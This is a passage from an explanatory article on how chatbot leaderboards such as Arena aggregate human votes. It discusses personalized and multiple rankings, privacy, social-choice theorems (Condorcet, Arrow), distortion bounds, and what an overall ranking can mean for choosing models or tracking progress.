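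The rankings the algorithms chose suggest that this is a real problem. At λ = 0.35, the greedy portfolio consisted of rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge. None of them comes from English prompts, although English accounts for about half the battles. Small slices like these produce widely spread scores, as described earlier, and therefore confident predictions. At λ = 0.05, seven rankings covered 95% of votes, which means that for each of those votes at least one ranking gave the winner a 95% or higher chance of winning. Human preferences between chatbots are unlikely to be that predictable.

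A fair test would assign each vote to a ranking before looking at the outcome, for example by the language of the prompt, and then measure how well the rankings predict new votes. Prompt-to-Leaderboard passed such a test by predicting held-out votes from the prompt alone.

Moondra and colleagues also chose portfolios of chatbots, and report that six well-chosen models cover twice as many votes as the global top six. To estimate whether a chatbot that wasn't in a battle would have satisfied the voter, they used the rankings that had predicted the vote well. Their published coverage figures can't all be on the same scale. DeepSeek-R1 alone covers 29.5% of votes in the greedy portfolio, but the global top six, which includes it, covers only 20.9%. Adding models can't reduce coverage on a single scale, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the chosen six are.

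### A ranking for each person

The other extreme is to give every user their own ranking. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried this in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using the 2023 Arena release, which has user IDs. Only 115 of its 13,383 users had taken part in at least 25 battles. For each of those 115, they fitted a ranking to the user's votes and measured its correlation with the global ranking.

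The average correlation was 0.43 with vote-by-vote Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is a poor guide for most people, and suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive than Elo to individual preferences.

Noise could explain much of this result. The users had an average of 59 prompts each, which gives each of the 20 models about six battles. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, even a user whose preferences matched those scores exactly would show a correlation of only about 0.5 after that many votes. The Elo correlation isn't far below that, so the users' votes do contain information about the shared order. If Bradley–Terry scores computed from the same votes barely correlate with that order, the more likely reason is that they become unstable with so little data.

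Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict personal scores from the topics and writing style of a user's prompts. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average scores for everyone. But they measured the improvement on just 18 users, the same 18 whose results they had used to choose the prediction model's design, so the figures are probably too optimistic.

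According to *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), a stable personal ranking would require each person to compare dozens of models on hundreds of prompts. Its leaderboard instead lets users choose topics and describe what they want from an answer, and a reward model judges the chatbots by those criteria. Two rankings based on opposite preferences about length had a Kendall correlation of −0.83, so they disagreed on the order of about nine in ten pairs of chatbots. This shows that the rankings respond to instructions, but real users weigh length against other qualities and may not know how much it affects their own votes.

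### Data, privacy and ease of use

These approaches ask different things of the site and its users:

| Approach | Data needed | Privacy | Reader's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One representative list | Several linked battles per user | The site must link each user's votes | Try the top few models |
| Several lists | Enough votes for each list | Votes can stay unlinked | Choose the right list |
| Personal ranking | Hundreds of votes, or stated criteria | The site may need a profile of the user | Vote often or describe preferences |

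The representative list needs more votes from each person than Arena has usually collected. In single example runs of the Arena simulation, the method with a guarantee used 39,080 users, with a median of 24 battles each and a maximum of 95. The version that adds one model at a time used 74,150 users, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 45. Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average. A site with millions of visitors could find enough willing people, but frequent voters may have different preferences from everyone else.

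Linking a person's votes also links their prompts, which can reveal a lot about them. Gârbacea and colleagues used the anonymised IDs in the 2023 release to describe the interests and tone of individual users, including one whose prompts concentrated on history and government. A site could keep the links private and publish only the final list, but outside researchers then couldn't check whether the list was stable. Separate lists for each language or task avoid this problem because the site only needs to know what kind of prompt each vote concerns.

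A representative list looks like an ordinary leaderboard, so it is easy to use but also to misread. In the divided population, f would rank third even though it loses to every other model by majority vote. That ranking helps someone who tries all of the top three models, but misleads someone who thinks third place means third best on average. The list is of little use to a company that wants one chatbot for all its staff, because local stability does not restrict which model comes first.

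When a leaderboard has several lists, readers need to know which one applies to them. Choosing by language is usually easy, but choosing by task is harder because most people use a chatbot for more than one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lets people select and weight kinds of prompts and watch the ranking change. The paper's small-scale interviews and observations suggest that the interface makes evaluation more transparent, though users still have to know what they will ask a chatbot to do.

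## What one overall ranking can mean

A site that offers special lists can still publish one overall ranking, as Arena does. That ranking can be an estimate of which models are really better, a poll of the site's visitors, or a collective decision about which models deserve the top places. Each interpretation needs different evidence.

### An estimate of quality

Suppose one model in each pair really is better, and voters sometimes fail to see it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how likely the majority is to be right in such cases. If each voter independently picks the better option 55% of the time, the majority among 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and the majority among 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. Peyton Young extended the idea to whole rankings, which gave Kemeny's rule its statistical justification.

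Other rules have similar justifications. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2005 that any voting rule that awards scores finds the most likely truth under some pattern of voter mistakes, according to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025). Choosing a rule on these grounds therefore means assuming that voters make a particular pattern of mistakes. Kemeny's rule suits voters who misjudge every pair equally often, while Bradley–Terry suits voters who make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is large, which is more believable for chatbots.

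The most direct evidence for this interpretation comes from graduate students who re-judged users' battles. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS drew random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two other models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, apparently 160 for each pair. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and didn't know which model had written which answer.

GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles under every judge. Two judges who usually choose the same model will often agree, even if they share nothing beyond that overall preference. The last column below estimates how often they would agree for this reason alone, based on each judge's win rates and excluding ties.

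| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Actual agreement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Users and first student | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Users and second student | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | Both students | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and first student | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users and second student | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Both students | 79% | 76% |

Much of the agreement between users and students, then, was about which model was better overall, and that matters most for a ranking. The users also gave GPT-4-Turbo lower win rates than the students did, 81% against Llama compared with 87% and 89%. Careless voting would have this effect, because it pulls win rates toward 50% without changing the winner. But these were easy pairs, so the check doesn't show whether users and experts would agree about two leading models ten points apart.

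Condorcet's calculation also assumes that voters make mistakes independently and are right more than half the time. If 55% of voters fall for a confident wrong answer, collecting more votes makes that answer more likely to win.

If everyone judges the same quality, some groups may make more mistakes than others, but with enough votes they should all produce the same ranking. An early LMSYS comparison of topics partly fits this prediction. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of 30 prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of 30 prompts about films. GPT-4 was ahead on every topic tested, so one ranking of the two models fits all the topics, although no single gap between their scores could describe both win rates.

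The order of closer models can change with the task, as it did for o1-mini and GPT-4o, or with the voter's age, as it did on Prolific's leaderboard. Haghtalab and colleagues consider Arena's main conceptual flaw to be its assumption of a generic or average voter, and argue that there may be no single measure of quality.

Majority cycles are rare on Arena, but that doesn't answer this objection. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a score can represent the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. A score can therefore match every majority even when the voters form two camps with opposite ideas of quality. A single quality is a reasonable approximation for models that are far apart, but a poor one for close rivals whose order depends on the task or the voter.

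### A poll of the site's visitors

A ranking read as a poll doesn't require a true order of the models. When every pair has equal weight, Arena ranks models by their Borda scores, so a higher-ranked model is more likely to be preferred to a random rival by a random visitor with a random prompt. The formal definition LMSYS gave in 2024 is close to this, since it uses the scores that best fit the whole population of battles, with all pairs equally common.

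This makes the ranking meaningful even if visitors disagree about everything, but it describes only those visitors, their prompts and the models on the list. LMSYS expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models, and warned that their chats might not resemble use in businesses or specialised fields. Arena has since attracted a far larger audience, but its visitors are still self-selected. More votes reduce sampling error but do not make the voters more representative of other people.

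Performance against a random rival is also an odd standard for someone choosing between two particular models. A direct comparison of the two is more relevant, and the model that wins it can have the lower overall score, as in the example with five voters.

Even an accurate poll doesn't settle what anyone should do. If a school buys the top-ranked chatbot, pupils who wanted another can reasonably ask why this way of counting votes is fair.

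### A collective decision

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 limits what a fair rule can be. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate it for leaderboards. Suppose there are at least three models and at least two voters, each with a complete and consistent ranking in which ties are allowed. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of voters' rankings.
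- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter strictly prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.
- Its order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter's strict preferences always determine the result.

Bradley–Terry with equal weights violates the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and satisfies the others. That is why, among the five voters, improving B alone could put C ahead of A. Copeland, Kemeny and Ranked Pairs also violate independence. Reporting only the pairwise majorities would satisfy it, but the majorities can form a cycle.

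How serious this loss is depends on what the ranking is for. If it is an estimate of quality, the results against B are useful evidence. Suppose A and C have met only 20 times but each has met B 1,000 times. A statistician who ignored B would throw away most of the evidence about A and C. If the ranking is a collective decision, B's influence is harder to defend, especially if A's maker can add more models like B.

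In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, Maskin (2024) argues that the independence condition is too strong to justify, and that a suitably modified version removes the impossibility, even when further axioms for majority rule are added. The case for Borda scoring also supports relaxing the condition, because the distance between two candidates in a voter's ranking can show how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, unless near-copies of a candidate create that distance.

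Some overall rankings can be meaningful despite Arrow's theorem. One of the theorem's conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, is that a procedure must handle any coherent preferences voters might have. A rule that fails for some combinations of rankings may still work well for the ones that occur in practice. If all voters have the same ranking, for instance, a rule can return that ranking. The theorem also has no bearing on how accurate a poll is.

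### Disagreement with enough structure

Gordienko and colleagues describe three kinds of disagreement under which pairwise majority produces a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. Their "voters" are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, that each rank the models.

Preferences are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that each voter has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. For example, on questions about ageing, a preview version of GPT-4 ranked first for accuracy, GPT-3.5 for speed, and an older GPT-4 for brevity. If each metric counts as a voter, these preferences are single-peaked with the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line, and it beats each of the other models by two metrics to one.

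Preferences are group-separable if every set of three or more models can be split into two parts so that each voter ranks all of one part above all of the other, though voters may disagree about which part is better. Chatbot users would fit this pattern if some ranked every chatty model above every terse one, the rest did the reverse, and the chatty models and the terse models each split further in the same way. Like the single-peaked condition, group-separability guarantees a strict ranking when the number of voters is odd.

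The strictest condition allows any two voters to disagree about only one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues tested how often these conditions hold, using language models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They paired each of 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of three to six metrics. In 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations, at least one condition held in all 57 subjects. For individual subjects, the majorities formed a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

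The choice of metrics explains much of this success. Four of the six were closely related measures of accuracy:

| Three metrics used | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.8% | 80.8% |

On OpenML, a separate collection of machine-learning results, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions. Forty still had a consistent majority ranking, and another 21 had a Condorcet winner. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them is weak evidence against a ranking.

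None of these tests involved human voters. With millions of people, a few unusual rankings would break all three conditions, and Arena doesn't have the full rankings needed to check. It could still follow the paper's advice to test the majorities directly and publish their ranking if it is consistent. If it isn't, the site can look for a model that beats all the others and, if there is none, publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Arena's uncertain results between closely matched models would make that group hard to identify.

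### How much voters care

Even consistent majorities can choose a model that helps users less than another would, because a vote counts the same whether the user barely noticed a difference or found the losing answer useless. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much benefit users can lose this way.

They suppose that each user values every model somewhere between 0 and 1, and that the chance of voting for model x over model y depends on the difference:

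P(user votes for x over y) = σ(β × (value of x − value of y))

The constant β sets how reliably users vote for the model they value more. At β = 4.6, a user who values one model at 1 and the other at 0 votes for the first 99% of the time. A rule's distortion is the average value of the best model divided by the average value of the model the rule chooses, measured in the population where this ratio is largest.

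Suppose 19% of users value model A at 1 and all its rivals at 0, perhaps because only A can do their specialised work. The other 81% value A at 0 and every rival at 0.1. At β = 4.6, A wins 99% of the minority's votes and 39% of the majority's, or about half overall. The rivals split evenly with one another, so every contest looks like a draw, although A's average value is 0.19 and each rival's is 0.08. If the minority shrinks to 18%, A loses narrowly to every rival and comes last, even though its average value is still more than twice theirs.

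This happens because the curve flattens as the difference in value grows. Raising the difference from 0 to 0.1 increases the chance of winning by 11 percentage points, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.6 points. Strong preferences therefore have too little influence on the total.

With one vote per user and a large number of models, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

d(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

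At β = 4.6, the limit d(β) is about 2.34, and maximal lotteries achieve it exactly. The Borda count, and so Bradley–Terry with equal weights, has a worst case above d(β) but no higher than d(β)², which is about 5.5 at the same β. When β is very large, Borda's worst case is at least about twice that of maximal lotteries.

Gölz and colleagues apply these limits directly to Arena. Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually keep it close to its starting version, and under that restriction the distortion of the standard method can grow exponentially with β. This is the most alarming of the paper's results for training, but it does not carry over to leaderboards, which have no such restriction.

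The paper also proves that distortion can be unlimited when some pairs meet much more often than others, and raises this as a concern about Arena's sampling. Arena's inverse-probability weights correct much of this problem, but not for pairs that rarely or never met.

These are worst cases for first place, so they don't imply that Arena's leader is a bad choice, and they don't measure errors further down the list. They also assume that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's, which can't be established from votes.

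### What repeated votes would add

Asking the same person to compare the same two models several times would reveal some of the missing information. In the example with a 19% minority, suppose every user voted three times on A and one rival. A would win all three votes from about 23% of users and lose all three from about 19%. This imbalance would show that A's supporters feel more strongly than its opponents, even though the votes split evenly overall.

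Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, turn this into a general method. If p is the chance that a user chooses A on a given task, the difference in value is the log-odds of p divided by β, and

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k

where k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. The term pᵏ is the chance that A wins k votes in a row, so a site can estimate each term by counting unbroken runs. Single votes reveal only the average of p, which can point to the wrong model.

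The number of repeats required grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two models, so halving that gap adds a roughly constant number of repeats. One version of the method uses a random number of votes from each person and gives extra weight to the rarer long runs. In simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per user-task pair, though a few users had to vote many more times.

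The proof assumes that β is known and the same for everyone, and that repeated votes are independent. A person shown the same two answers again would probably repeat the first vote. To get independent votes, a site would need new answers from both models each time, and users willing to keep reading them.

### Choosing a default for everyone

An employer that provides one chatbot for all its staff needs a model that does well across many people and tasks, which is close to what the overall ranking measures. The best defence of using the ranking here is that it rewards broad support over a narrow majority. If the leader also beats every rival by majority, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have done in Khalaf and colleagues' analysis, voting rules based on head-to-head majorities would choose it too.

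But the staff may not resemble Arena's visitors, and a model that wins slightly more votes may help them less. Some important qualities also barely affect the votes. LMSYS acknowledged that its study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety, which a hospital might put first. The ranking is therefore better for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice. About 400 decisive votes from the staff, on their own requests, would be enough to tell a 55% preference for one of two finalists from an even split.

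### Choosing one for oneself

The top-ranked model is a sensible first choice for someone who doesn't know how their tastes differ from other people's. A large gap is especially informative, since a model with a 200-point lead should win about three quarters of its battles with the lower-ranked model.

A small gap is much less useful, because it can result from two firmly opposed groups of voters. A 28-point lead means that A wins 54% of its battles with B. If the other 46% of votes come from people who always prefer B, the ranking is wrong for nearly half of users.

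Trying both models on a few of their own prompts helps readers most in that situation, because the same model will keep winning. If the results are mixed, they lose little by choosing either. Readers who test only the top three could still miss a model that suits them, a problem that locally stable lists are meant to solve.

### Measuring progress over time

Votes on new prompts have two advantages over fixed tests. LMSYS points out that the questions in a fixed test can leak into training data, which makes later scores unreliable. A fixed test also has a maximum score, whereas a better model can keep winning battles. If a new model wins 64% of its battles against its predecessor, with the same visitors voting in the same month, those visitors clearly prefer it.

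Using years of scores to measure how much chatbots have improved is much riskier. Bradley–Terry scores depend only on differences between models, so they could stay the same if every chatbot got worse by the same amount. Fixing one old model's score provides a reference point, but only while that model keeps competing. After that, the gap between it and a new model has to be estimated through chains of intermediate opponents, and the audience and prompts may have changed between those comparisons.

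Adding up the wins of a company's new models over its earlier ones would also be misleading, because contests between related models tend to be more one-sided than their results against unrelated models imply. A 100-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in usefulness, since it could come from better layout or from correct answers to harder questions.

Arena could measure progress more directly by keeping several old models in the pool and having current visitors compare them with new ones. Repeating some battles with prompts saved from earlier years would help separate changes in the models from changes in what people ask. The share of "both are bad" votes could add some information about absolute quality, although people may choose that option more often as they come to expect better answers.
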